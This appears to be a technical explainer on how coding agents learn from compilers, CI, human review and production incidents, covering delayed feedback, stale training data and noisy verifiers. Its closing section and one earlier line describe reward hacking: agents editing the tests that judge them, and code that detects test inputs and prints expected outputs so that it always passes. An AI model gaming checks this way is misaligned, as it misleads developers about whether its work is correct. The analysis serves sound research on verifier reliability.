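# Fast and slow reward signals for AI agents: automated checks, continuous integration, human review and production outcomes

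## How agents learn from feedback, and the four sources compared

A coding agent is a language model that works on software in steps. It reads files, edits them, runs commands and looks at the output until it marks the task as done. Such agents now propose many changes to real projects. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, studied 33,596 proposals that five commercial agents made to public projects between December 2024 and July 2025.

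Each code change an agent proposes goes through several judgements. A compiler accepts or rejects it within seconds, and tests take from a minute to half an hour. A colleague reviews it later in the day, and over the following weeks it either works for real users or fails. Human programmers learn from all of these judgements, but an agent learns from one only if somebody has built a procedure that uses it to change the agent's later behaviour. The judgements also differ considerably in how soon they arrive and how reliable they are.

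### Agents, policies and rewards

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes how the code-editor company trained its own model, gives usable definitions. The agent starts with a prompt x, which states the task, and an environment, which is a codebase in an isolated container where the agent can run code. It then takes actions a₁, a₂ and so on. Each action makes one or more tool calls and returns a response y. For example, an action might search for every place that uses a certain function, and the response would be a list of those places.

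The policy is the rule that picks the next action, given the task and everything that has happened so far. It is written π_θ(aᵢ | x, a₁, y₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₋₁) and gives a probability for each action the agent could take at step i. The θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts (Composer 2 has about a trillion). Because the weights determine the policy, updating them changes how likely the agent is to take each action.

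The agent receives a reward at the end of a run, a number that represents how good the result was. Cursor bases it on whether the code is correct, how succinct it is and whether it follows good engineering practice. Other developers use only the tests, giving a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fail. Any verdict on an action can serve as a reward signal once someone turns it into a number and uses it to change the policy.

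Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that change a policy on the strength of such rewards, without a worked solution to copy. For code the usual recipe is to take one problem, let the agent attempt it several times, score the attempts, and adjust the weights so that the better-scored attempts become more likely. *Ockhamareto* (2026), a paper on training models to write tests, describes the common version of this, called Group Relative Policy Optimization. It compares each attempt with the others in its group. In the simplest form, the advantage of attempt j is its reward minus the group's average:

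Aⱼ = rⱼ − (r₁ + … + r_K) / K

Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a problem and two pass the tests. The average reward is 0.5, so the passing attempts get an advantage of +0.5 and the failing ones −0.5. Training then makes every action in the passing attempts somewhat more likely, including pointless ones, and every action in the failing attempts somewhat less likely. A penalty keeps the new policy from moving too far from a reference version. If all four attempts pass, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from that problem. A check that nearly every attempt passes therefore provides little training signal, even if it is instant and never wrong.

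Some versions also divide by the spread of the scores within the group. Cursor leaves that step out because dividing magnifies trivial differences in behaviour among equally correct attempts.

### Three uses of the same verdict

An agent can use feedback without being trained on it. Most often, a failed test is used to correct the work in progress. The error message goes into the agent's context, the text the model reads before it picks its next action, and the agent tries again. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) presents a system that works entirely this way. After each turn in which the agent changes code, the system inserts a short message naming any changed function with too many branching paths and any changed line that the tests never execute. The agent can then clean up the code before it continues. The model's weights don't change, so the agent is the same when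 it starts its next task.

The same failure can also be converted into a numerical reward in a training run and change the model's weights. This is slower and takes many verdicts, but the effect carries over to unrelated tasks. Such training usually takes place in simulated projects before release, but Cursor also trains on interactions with live users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the cycle. The company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' interactions with the current model, converts their reactions into rewards, computes new weights, checks the updated model for regressions and releases it. Each round takes about five hours.

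The verdict can instead change something outside the model. Many teams have several models at different prices and use a router (or routing policy), a rule that sends each task to one of them. If the cheap model keeps failing on database work, the router can learn to send that work elsewhere. Agents can also keep notes, such as lessons, stored procedures or past fixes, and look them up on later tasks. *ENGRAM* (2026) sorts learning methods by whether they change the weights of the acting model or the stored experience outside it, and it does not count training a router for skills as a change to the model. This distinction is useful because better routing and a better model need different amounts of evidence and fail in different ways, even though they may look the same to the person who hands over a task.

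A large part of that difference is how easily a lesson can be undone. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 108 methods, ranks the places where an agent can store a lesson by depth, from notes and tools, through the program that organises the agent's work, down to the weights. The deeper the change, the more later decisions it affects and the harder it is to trace or reverse. Nobody can delete a bad habit spread over a trillion weights the way they can delete a bad note from a file.

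Zhou and colleagues also insist that a passing test is evidence about the software under the conditions the test covers, not evidence that the agent has improved. An agent can make a correct fix but write a note that generalises far too broadly, and a failed attempt may contain the right diagnosis followed by a clumsy edit. Showing that the agent has improved requires comparing it with its earlier self on later tasks.

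The survey also separates four moments: when the evidence appears, when someone or something proposes a change to the agent, when that change takes effect, and when the agent first uses it. Latency, the time between an action and the verdict on it, includes only the wait for the evidence. A compiler error may arrive in a second even though the next training run is days away.

### The path of a change, with an example

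Programmers on a shared project work on separate copies of the code, called branches. GitHub's *About pull requests* defines a pull request as a proposal to merge the changes on one branch into another. Other people can discuss and review the changes there before they are merged, which means accepted into the project. Programmers can later revert a merged change by making a further change that undoes it.

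Continuous integration, or CI, began as the practice of adding code to the shared project often, so that errors show up early and are easier to find, as GitHub's *Continuous integration* explains. The name now also covers the automated system that builds the whole project and runs its wider tests on every proposed change. Once a change reaches production, the live system that people use, it can contribute to an incident, which is an outage, slowdown or fault bad enough that someone has to step in.

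The following example is illustrative; the events and the times are made up. An online shop has a page that lists a customer's past orders, and it loads slowly. An agent gets the task of speeding up the database query behind it. It rewrites the query and adds an index to the orders table. An index is a sorted side-list that lets the database find rows without reading the whole table, at the price of a little extra work whenever a row is added. Counting from the edit, the verdicts arrive like this:

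- After 5 seconds, the type check passes. It confirms that the pieces of code fit together, for instance that nothing passes a date where a number should go.
- After 1 minute, the local tests pass. The page still shows the right orders.
- After 30 minutes, CI passes. Nothing else in the project has broken.
- After 9 hours, a reviewer reads the pull request, asks for a clearer name, approves it and merges it.
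- After three weeks, there is an incident. The month-end billing job writes several million rows to the orders table, each write now has to update the index too, the job overruns into the morning, and customers can't pay.

The early verdicts were correct about what they covered. The code fit together, and the page showed the right orders. But the shop wanted both a faster page and a working checkout, and nothing had tested the checkout until the billing job ran.

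The incident could be the wrong verdict on this edit, and the others could be right. The billing job may already have been so close to its limit that it would have overrun a month later anyway, or another team may have doubled its size the week before. An incident reflects something people care about, but that doesn't make it an accurate measure of a particular edit. A verdict's reliability is how well it tracks whether the work was good. Random error, consistent bias and leaving part of the work unexamined can all reduce it.

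### The four sources side by side

Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort feedback for coding agents into three tiers by scope, latency and trust. The inner loop takes seconds to minutes and covers compilers, type checks and tests. The middle loop takes minutes to hours and includes reviewers' requests and broader quality checks. The outer loop takes days to weeks and includes pull request acceptance, reverts, incidents and customer feedback. They call the outer loop closest to ground truth, but delayed and confounded.

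A slightly different grouping of feedback sources works better for understanding what an agent can learn. It separates CI from the checks an agent runs itself, because CI comes later and tests the change against the whole project. It also separates a reviewer's approval from production outcomes, because approval is only a person's prediction of them.

The typical delay for CI comes from CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026), which draws on 28 million runs on the company's own platform in September 2025. The typical time until a human first reviews an agent's pull request comes from Kraishan, and the other typical delays come from the tiers of Gorinova and colleagues. The share of pull requests that get a human review comes from *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), which followed agents' work on public GitHub projects.

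| Source | Typical delay | What it measures | What it misses | Cost per verdict | Share of actions that ever get one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local checks: compiler, types, tests | Seconds to minutes | Whether the code builds and passes the tests chosen | Anything nobody wrote a test for | Seconds of computing | Nearly all, whenever the agent runs them |
| Continuous integration | Median 2.2 minutes, mean 9.9 (CircleCI) | Whether the change works with the rest of the project | Design, real traffic, real data | Minutes of machine time | Every pull request, in projects that use CI |
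| Human review | Median 1 to 4 hours for four agents, 12.6 for a fifth (Kraishan) | Whether a person finds the change correct, readable and wanted | Faults that do not show on reading | A developer's time and attention | Under half of merged agent pull requests in mid-2025, rising toward 86% by early 2026 (Agarwal and colleagues) |
| Production outcomes | Days to weeks, sometimes months | Whether the change holds up in use | Harm nobody reports; which change caused it | Harm to users, plus the repair | Merged changes only, and most bring no event at all |

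The example's 30 minutes for CI is slow by these figures but not strange for a large project, since a mean more than four times the median implies a long tail of slow runs. Nine hours for the reviewer is ordinary. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes by agents, covers work much like the example and reports a median of 1.2 hours to a merge and 24.3 hours to a rejection. Nine hours falls within the middle half of cases in both groups. Because approvals tend to come sooner than rejections, an early count of verdicts overstates the approval rate.

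The last column depends heavily on what counts as an action. Most merged pull requests from agents now get some human review, but much of what agents do never becomes a pull request. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, split real conversations between users and agents into segments, each running from one request to the end of the work on it. They could link only 6% of about 152,000 segments to a pull request with a known outcome. For 4% of the segments, they could compute how many of the agent's lines remained in the final merged change.

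The table leaves out two complications. The first is that an agent can often edit the tests that judge it. Gorinova and colleagues treat this as a separate axis, distinguishing signals that the judged system can reach from those it can't, such as a human's comments or a business result. The second is that agents can also review code. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that they should, and that review should become a check like compilation, which runs and then passes or blocks the change. That would cut the delay from hours to seconds, but it would also replace a person's opinion with a model's. Because that changes the source of the signal as well as its speed, "human review" in this report means only review by people.

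### Learn now or wait

An agent can learn often from a shallow signal or wait for a better one. The three weeks before the incident in the example are long enough for 56 nine-hour reviews done one after another, about 1,000 runs of CI, or 30,000 runs of the local tests. A company with thousands of agents can wait for thousands of reviews at once, so a long delay doesn't have to mean few verdicts, but they will be about an older version of the model. At Cursor's pace of a new version every five hours, the model that wrote the query would be about a hundred versions out of date by the time the billing job failed.

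Zhou and colleagues describe the choice of timing as a trade-off between responsiveness and breadth of evidence. They say the right moment depends on how uncertain the evidence is, how deep the change to the agent goes, how widely the agent will reuse it and how hard it would be to reverse. This advice is easy to follow for notes and routers. The shop could add a line about the billing job to the agent's notes the same afternoon and delete it if it proved wrong. Their advice suggests waiting longer before changing weights, because a mistaken lesson there spreads far and is hard to remove.

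Yet weight updates, which most need good evidence, also suffer most from delays in getting it. Jackson and colleagues value the five-hour cycle because it lets them train the model on data that the same model, or a nearly identical one, has just produced. Older data makes training harder and raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. They also expect agents to take on longer tasks and return to the user only every few hours, with feedback that will be "less frequent but also crisper".

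## Latency: what a late reward costs a learner

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) measures latency, the wait between an action and its result, in rounds. The learner acts in round t and sees the result at the end of round t + τₜ, where τₜ is the delay. Several results can be outstanding at once, and they can arrive out of order, so a quick rejection of Tuesday's change may arrive before the approval of Monday's.

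A router's feedback delay is often better measured in decisions made before a result arrives than in hours. A router that assigns two tasks an hour, day and night, makes 18 decisions before a nine-hour review comes back and about 1,000 before an incident shows up three weeks later. If the company grows tenfold, both counts grow tenfold, even though reviews take no longer. For a model in training, the relevant count is the number of weight updates since it acted.

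### Sparsity, censoring and the update interval

People often call rewards "late" when the problem is something other than latency, such as sparsity, which means that few actions ever get a verdict. Wang and colleagues could link 6% of conversation segments to a known outcome, and that share would be no larger if every pull request closed within a minute. Waiting doesn't help with sparsity. By contrast, if every change got its verdict after exactly a month, the learner would have a complete record that lagged by a month.

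An outcome is censored if it has not happened by the time one looks but still may. Twenty days after the edit to the orders table, the shop had seen no incident, but it could not yet tell whether one would come.

The update interval is the time between one change to the learner's policy and the next. *Adversarially Batched Online Learning* (2026) treats each result in a batch as if it arrived when the batch ended, so the wait for the next update can be compared directly with latency. In a batch of 100 decisions, the first result waits for 99 more decisions and the last for none, so the average wait is 49.5 decisions. A team whose router updates once a night therefore gains little from cutting its tests from ten minutes to one.

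### Regret in the worst case

The standard way to measure how much a delay hurts a learner uses a bandit problem, in which the learner picks one of K options each round and sees only that option's result. For example, a router choosing among four models finds out how the chosen model did on a task, but never how the other three would have done.

Regret is the reward that the learner lost compared with always taking the best single option:

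R = max over options i of [r₁(i) + … + r_T(i)] − [r₁(a₁) + … + r_T(a_T)]

Here rₜ(i) is the reward option i would have earned in round t, and aₜ is the option the learner took. If the best single model would have completed 7,000 of 10,000 tasks and the router's choices completed 6,800, the regret is 200.

Suppose nothing limits how the results behave. They may drift, jump or follow a pattern that an opponent designed to mislead the learner, which is why theorists call this setting adversarial. For a fixed delay of d rounds, *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits* (2016) proves that the lowest regret any learner can guarantee is of order √((K + d)T), ignoring logarithmic factors. With four models and 10,000 tasks, which is about seven months of work for the router above, the formula gives:

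| Delay d, in decisions | Delay at two tasks an hour | √((4 + d) × 10,000) | Relative to no delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 200 | 1 |
| 100 | about two days | 1,020 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | about three weeks | 3,170 | 15.8 |

Because the formula drops constants, only the ratios between its values are meaningful, and the 200 does not predict 200 failed tasks. Waiting three weeks for each verdict makes the guarantee about sixteen times worse.

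The d arises because an opponent can keep each model's results fixed for a block of d + 1 rounds and then redraw them. The first result from each block reaches the learner only after the block is over, so the learner in effect makes one blind decision per block, with d + 1 times as much at stake as in a single round. There are T/(d + 1) blocks, and chance fluctuations over them grow with the square root of their number. Multiplying that square root by the d + 1 rounds in each block gives (d + 1) × √(T/(d + 1)) = √((d + 1)T).

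K and d are added inside the root, which keeps the bound lower than if they were multiplied. A cruder method would run d + 1 separate learners in rotation, so that each has its last result before its next turn. This removes the delay for each learner, but the learners don't share data, and the regret is of order √((d + 1)KT). At d = 100, that gives 2,010 instead of 1,020. An early sign of each result can also lower the bound, though Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023) found in *Delayed Bandits* that it does so only in some settings.

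When delays are uneven, as they are in practice, their total matters. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) gives the best regret bound as √(KT) + √D, where D is the sum of all the delays. Over 10,000 rounds, if one result in a hundred comes 1,000 rounds late and the others come at once, D is 100,000 and its square root is about 320, compared with 3,160 if every result were that late. A few very late results therefore add relatively little to the bound. However, this kind of analysis puts every round's loss on a scale from 0 to 1, so a checkout that stops working counts no more than a task that fails.

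### Why delay costs less in a stable world

Suppose each model has a fixed success rate and the result of each task is an independent draw from it. Joulani and colleagues show that delay then only adds to the regret of the methods they analyse. Delay multiplies the regret of these methods in the adversarial setting, which makes the harsh assumption that an opponent can change the results just in time.

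The reason is that the order of the results no longer matters. One result from model B is as good as any other. Joulani and colleagues use this by running an ordinary no-delay algorithm inside a wrapper that keeps a queue of results for each option. When the inner algorithm asks for a result from B, the wrapper takes one from B's queue. If the queue is empty, the wrapper keeps sending real tasks to B until a result turns up. The inner algorithm behaves just as it would without delay, and the only extra cost is the surplus of tasks that went to B in the meantime:

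expected regret ≤ regret without delay + Σᵢ Δᵢ × E[Gᵢ]

Δᵢ is the gap between the best option's success rate and option i's, and Gᵢ is the largest number of results from option i pending at once.

Suppose the four models complete 70%, 60%, 60% and 50% of tasks. With a delay of 100 decisions, at most 100 results per model can be outstanding, so delay adds at most (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2) × 100 = 40 failed tasks. With a delay of 1,000, it adds at most 400. The bound omits no constants, so these are actual limits. They are the same whether the router handles 10,000 tasks or a million, while the worst-case loss keeps growing with the square root of the number of tasks.

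This result assumes that delay doesn't depend on the outcome, which is false for code review, where rejections take much longer than merges. Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour (2026), in *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay*, show that if the learner treats its options as unrelated, the added loss of reward remains about the largest expected delay of any option, even when delay depends on outcome. Many learners instead describe options by n features, such as a model's size and price, so that a result for one option also informs the estimates for others. When expected reward is linear in those features, outcome-dependent delay adds √n times as much loss as outcome-independent delay, or four times as much with 16 features. For learners that predict rewards with a neural network, Moghimi, Jose and Moothedath (2025), in *Neural Contextual Bandits Under Delayed Feedback Constraints*,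 derive an added loss that depends on the average delay and does not grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They assume that very long delays are exponentially rare, which is doubtful for faults in production.

The assumption of stability is harder to defend. Providers replace models, and teams rewrite the projects that the models work on. Suppose a new set of models with unknown success rates arrives every six weeks, and the router learns only from incidents three weeks later. It gets about 2,000 tasks per generation and assigns the first half of them before it receives any feedback. The upper bound of 400 extra failures is then uninformative, because picking models at random would cause only about 200. The failures that delay adds matter little if they occur once, but a router that depends on production outcomes may incur them again with every release.

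### When the model changes before the verdict arrives

Training a model's weights adds a problem that a simple bandit doesn't have. The group-comparison method from the last section assumes on-policy data, meaning attempts by the version now in training, but a late verdict is about an attempt by an older version.

The best evidence on how late rewards affect learning comes from asynchronous training, where engineers accept old data in exchange for speed. Attempts vary in length, and waiting for the slowest one leaves chips idle, so these systems let some machines generate attempts while others update the weights. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, measured 26 seconds per update with asynchronous training and 97 seconds with synchronous training. But the asynchronous model was less accurate, averaging 36.3% on maths problems against 41.1% for the synchronous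 one. When the model could also run code between steps, the gap widened to 29.2% against 45.1%. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports that accuracy also fell for three training algorithms as the number of updates per batch of data rose from 4 to 16.

The usual correction is importance weighting. If the current model is twice as likely as the old one to produce a given attempt, the attempt counts double:

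w = π_θ(y | x) / μ(y | x)

μ is the old policy, π_θ the current one, x the task and y the attempt. This weighting is correct on average, but the ratio for a whole attempt is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens became 1% more likely, the attempt would get a weight of about 21,000. In practice, some tokens become more likely and others less, so their ratios partly cancel, but a few attempts can still account for nearly all of the update.

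Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) track this in *Stable Asynchrony* with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². Four attempts of equal weight have an effective size of 4. If one has weight 10 and the others weight 1, the effective size drops to 1.6. In the runs that failed, the effective size collapsed first, then the policy moved sharply away from its earlier behaviour and accuracy fell.

Earlier methods cap extreme weights or discard the attempts that have them, which steadies training but biases it. Huang and colleagues also cap the weights, but they take smaller steps when the effective sample size drops and subtract a baseline chosen to reduce noise from the rewards. With data ten updates old, their model scored 71.6% on a maths benchmark and used 93 GPU-hours, compared with 72.0% and 134 GPU-hours for training without lag. Training stayed stable with data 128 updates old.

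The size of each update matters as much as the age of the data. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained two small Llama models without any special correction. They refreshed the generating copy every S updates and varied the learning rate, which sets how far an update moves the weights. The highest stable rate fell roughly in proportion to 1/S. At S = 32, cutting the rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ only delayed collapse from 32 updates to 320, while a rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸ was still stable after about 1,400. Unstable runs often improved at first, so a rising reward curve is weak evidence that training can tolerate its lag.

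Importance weights also leave one error uncorrected. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *COPC* that the estimated value of an action depends on what followed it, which the old model chose. Suppose an old version opened the right file and then got the edit wrong. The current version would have made the edit correctly, but the record still marks opening the file as a step towards failure. Correcting the value estimates as well as the weights beat the best competing asynchronous method by 2.0 points on maths and 2.8 on a search task, where most of the competitors collapsed late in training. The gains held at a lag of 64 updates.

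Much of an old attempt is still usable for training. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces collapse to a narrow group of updates, starting with penalties on tokens that the current model has already become much less likely to produce. Production feedback can lead to such updates because an incident report serves as a penalty on something an old version did. If the current model has mostly stopped doing it, training on the report may do more harm than ignoring it.

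Discarding old data is simpler, but it changes which problems the model trains on. Li and colleagues divide an attempt's lag into the updates that happen while the agent is working and those that happen while the finished attempt waits in a queue. Hard problems take longer, so a rule that discards by age alone tends to leave the easy ones. Their method is more lenient with a long attempt if the newer model would have produced its opening with similar probability. With code execution, it scored 47.9%, against 45.8% for discarding by age alone and 29.2% for the baseline, so discarding by age alone achieved most of the improvement.

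In all of these experiments, a program can score an attempt as soon as it ends. A late verdict adds a further wait. If training ran without pause at 26 seconds an update, three weeks would be about 70,000 updates, while the longest lag in these studies is 128 updates. The corrections should not be expected to work over such a long lag. The shop would do better to turn its incident into a new exercise, with the billing job included in the tests, and let the current model attempt it. The lesson would still be three weeks late, but the training data would come from the current model.

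Longer tasks will delay rewards further, and Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours before returning to the user. If a run takes a day, a type check at the end gives feedback on the first decision a day late, even if the check itself takes only five seconds.

### When "not yet" counts as "no"

A pull request stays open until it is reviewed, so a late review is easy to see. A late production outcome is harder to see, because nobody confirms that a change will never cause an incident. Whoever keeps the record has to decide how to count changes that have not caused an incident so far. The easy choice is to count them all as successes, but this favours recent changes, which have had less time to cause one.

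Suppose that harmful changes take 20 days on average to cause an incident, and that the share of incidents that have appeared after e days is 1 − exp(−e/20). An old model made 1,000 changes 60 days ago, of which 10% will eventually cause an incident. A new model made 1,000 changes a week ago, of which 15% will. By now, about 95% of the old model's incidents have appeared but only 30% of the new model's, so the record contains 95 incidents for the old model and 44 for the new one. A router that counts every change without a recorded incident as a success would rate the new model about half as risky, even though it is worse, and send it more work. Each additional change would start with no recorded incident, making the new model look even safer.

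Advertisers met this problem earlier, because a person may click on an advertisement today and buy the product next week. Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling Delayed Feedback in Display Advertising*, estimates two quantities together: the probability p that a purchase will ever come, and the rate λ at which purchases arrive if they do. A purchase after d days has likelihood p × λ × exp(−λd). A click with no purchase after e days has likelihood

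(1 − p) + p × exp(−λe)

The first term covers people who will never buy, and the second covers people who haven't bought yet. In the example, with incidents in place of purchases, the formula implies that 11% of the new model's changes with no incident so far will still cause one, compared with 0.6% of the old model's. When all the changes are the same age and the delay pattern is known, dividing the observed incidents by the fraction expected to have appeared by that age corrects the count. The old model's 95 incidents become 95/0.95 = 100 per thousand changes, and the new model's 44 become 44/0.295 ≈ 149, which correctly ranks the new model as worse.

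The corrected estimate is noisy at first because only about 5% of the incidents have appeared after one day. Each one therefore counts as twenty, and a single chance incident among 1,000 changes moves the estimate by two percentage points. The method also depends on the delay pattern. Few early incidents can mean either a safe model or slow faults, which are hard to distinguish from early data. The shop's index was harmless until the month-end billing job, but on the day before the job ran, the curve above would have shown nearly two thirds of the risk as already past.

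Bandit versions of the problem also assume that the learner knows the distribution of delays in advance. According to *Adversarial Bandits with Multi-User Delayed Feedback* (2023), Vernade and colleagues built one such version on Chapelle's framework. Schlisselberg and colleagues describe models in which a reward of zero never reaches the learner, however long it waits, and these also assume a known delay distribution.

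A team without that knowledge can set a deadline of, say, 60 days and count a change as safe only after that. In the example, this would miss only 5% of the incidents. But the router would receive each safe result 2,880 decisions late. If it learned from incidents as they came in and from successes only at the deadline, a new model would look worse than it is for its first two months.

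## Reliability: what a wrong reward does to learning

Reward signals are often wrong, though the analysis of delay assumed they were correct. A test suite can pass broken code within a second, and an incident report can attribute a failure to the wrong change after three weeks. The harm to learning depends partly on how often the signals are wrong, but more on whether the errors follow a pattern that the agent can learn.

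### What can be wrong with a verdict

Repeatability means that a check gives the same verdict each time it runs on the same work. A flaky test is not repeatable because it can pass and fail on the same code. Repeatability is the easiest property to measure because it requires only rerunning the check on unchanged code, without knowing whether the code is good.

Validity means that the verdict tracks what people want from the work. A perfectly repeatable check can still lack it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, describes an audit of four configurations of common programs for marking maths answers. They accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. Rerunning the strictest one would produce the same wrong rejections.

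Coverage is the part of the work that a check examines at all. The online shop's tests, for example, left out the billing job.

A check resists gaming if its verdicts still track good work after an agent has trained on them. Unlike the first three properties, this one can't be measured on a fixed set of finished work, because the agent's work changes in response to the check.

### Error rates and Youden's index

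Two numbers describe how often a pass-or-fail check is wrong. The false-positive rate is the share of bad solutions that it accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of good solutions that it rejects. Youden's index, which William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating medical tests, combines them:

J = 1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate

A check's J is the share of good solutions it accepts minus the share of bad solutions it accepts. A perfect check has J = 1, and a coin toss has J = 0. A check with a negative J accepts a larger share of bad solutions than of good ones.

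A check that accepts 95% of good solutions and 40% of bad ones has J = 0.55. If half of an agent's attempts are bad, 30% of the rewarded attempts are bad. If nine in ten attempts are bad, 79% of the rewarded attempts are bad. Under the group-comparison method, the agent still learns to favor good solutions in both cases, at least as long as the check's errors are random, because J determines the direction of learning and J hasn't changed.

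### From error rates to the direction of learning

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives this for the version of the group-comparison method that also divides by the spread of the rewards.

Let p be the share of attempts that are bad. The share that passes the check is then

q = (1 − p) × (share of good accepted) + p × (share of bad accepted)

Each reward is 0 or 1, so the spread, or standard deviation, is σ = √(q(1 − q)). An attempt's advantage is its reward minus q, divided by σ. Averaged over many attempts, a good solution gets (share of good accepted − q)/σ and a bad one gets (share of bad accepted − q)/σ. Subtracting the second from the first removes q and leaves the gap

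average advantage of good − average advantage of bad = J/σ

In the example with p = 0.5, q is 0.675 and σ is 0.468, so the gap is 0.55/0.468 ≈ 1.17. With a perfect check, q and σ would both be 0.5 and the gap would be 2.0. The faulty check still favours good solutions, but by a smaller margin.

The gap determines how fast the share of bad solutions changes during training:

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

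Here η is the learning rate. The factor p(1 − p) appears twice, once because a comparison needs both good and bad attempts, and again because a probability close to 0 or 1 moves little when the weights change. If the model never solves a problem, p is 1 and stays there, since there is no good attempt to make more likely.

Everything on the right except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J decides the outcome. When J is above zero, the bad share falls towards zero. When J is zero, the rewards carry no information and the model only drifts randomly. When J is below zero, training makes the model worse until nearly all its attempts are bad.

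Rad and colleagues summarise their result as "rate, not fate": when J is positive, errors in the check change how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. They put the slowdown at roughly 1/J, which is 1.8 for the example check. However, their equation implies that the slowdown grows as the model improves. Starting from p = 0.5, training with the faulty check takes 1.7 times as long as with a perfect one to bring the bad share down to 10%, but 2.6 times as long to bring it down to 1%. With a perfect check, σ shrinks as bad attempts become rare, and dividing by σ magnifies the remaining signal. The faulty check rejects 5% of good solutions however good the model gets, so σ never falls below about 0.22, which limits this magnification.

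### The code-generation experiment

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. The model made eight attempts at each problem, and tests checked whether each attempt was correct. The researchers randomly flipped some of the verdicts before the model received them. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 updates. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt.

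| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The sign of J predicted the direction every time. A J of just −0.1 destroyed nearly all of the model's ability.

The two rows with J = 0.3 differ because the speed of learning also depends on σ. On a problem that the model fails 87% of the time, the gap J/σ is about 1.6 when all the errors are false rejections and 0.7 when they are all false acceptances. In the first case, rewards are rare and go only to correct solutions, so each one is far above the group's average.

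The experiment is weaker evidence about final accuracy, because the runs stopped while their accuracies were still far apart. Rad and colleagues say they can't tell whether the noisy runs would have caught up.

### When random errors do change the destination

In the experiment, Rad and colleagues switched off the usual penalty for moving away from a reference version of the model. With the penalty on, the reward pushes the model away from the reference, the penalty pulls it back, and training settles where the two balance. Rad and colleagues show that a smaller J weakens the push from the reward, so the model settles closer to where it started. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that with a fixed penalty, final accuracy is strictly lower with random errors than without them, however long training lasts. "Rate, not fate" therefore applies to training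 without this penalty.

Models also differ in how much reward noise they can tolerate. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, and a Qwen model still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a maths benchmark, against 75.9% with clean rewards. But Gupta and Joshi note that a Llama model in the same work collapsed with only 30% flipped, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts slow progress at worst.

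If the error rates are known, the rewards can be corrected. El Mansouri and colleagues replace each observed reward r with

(r − false-positive rate) / J

For the example check, the corrected reward is 0.6/0.55 ≈ 1.09 for a pass and −0.4/0.55 ≈ −0.73 for a fail. It averages exactly 1 for a good solution, which passes 95% of the time, and 0 for a bad one.

This correction has no effect if the training method then divides by the spread of the corrected rewards, because subtracting a constant and rescaling leaves the normalised values unchanged. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of the spread that the true rewards would have had, or skip the division. Without the division, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J, which restores the reward's lost strength relative to the penalty but can't change which attempts the reward favours.

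They estimated the error rates by setting aside about 1,500 maths problems and corrupting half of the answers. The correction raised accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points on maths and 1.5 on code. But corrupted answers differ from the mistakes a model makes by itself, so the false-positive rate in training may not match the estimate.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) develops two corrections for checker errors. The backward correction gives an unbiased estimate of the true update but requires the checker's false-positive and false-negative rates. The forward correction reweights the terms of the update so that it points in the right direction on average, and requires only the false-negative rate. A small language model estimates that rate during training by rechecking some of the rejected answers. The forward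 correction was more stable under heavy noise. Gupta and Joshi report that it gained 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers.

### A bad solution that always passes

An average false-positive rate can hide large differences between bad solutions. Suppose a tenth of the bad solutions in the example are of a kind that always passes the check, such as code that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. If the other bad solutions pass a third of the time, the overall false-positive rate is still 40% and J is still 0.55.

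| Kind of solution | Share of attempts | Pass rate | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 95% | +0.59 |
| Bad, always passes | 5% | 100% | +0.69 |
| Other bad | 45% | 33% | −0.73 |

As training correctly suppresses the other bad solutions, the kind that always passes makes up a growing share of those that remain, so the false-positive rate rises. Once that share reaches 92.5%, bad solutions pass as often as good ones and J is zero. Beyond that point, training makes the model worse because J is negative, approaching 0.95 − 1 = −0.05.

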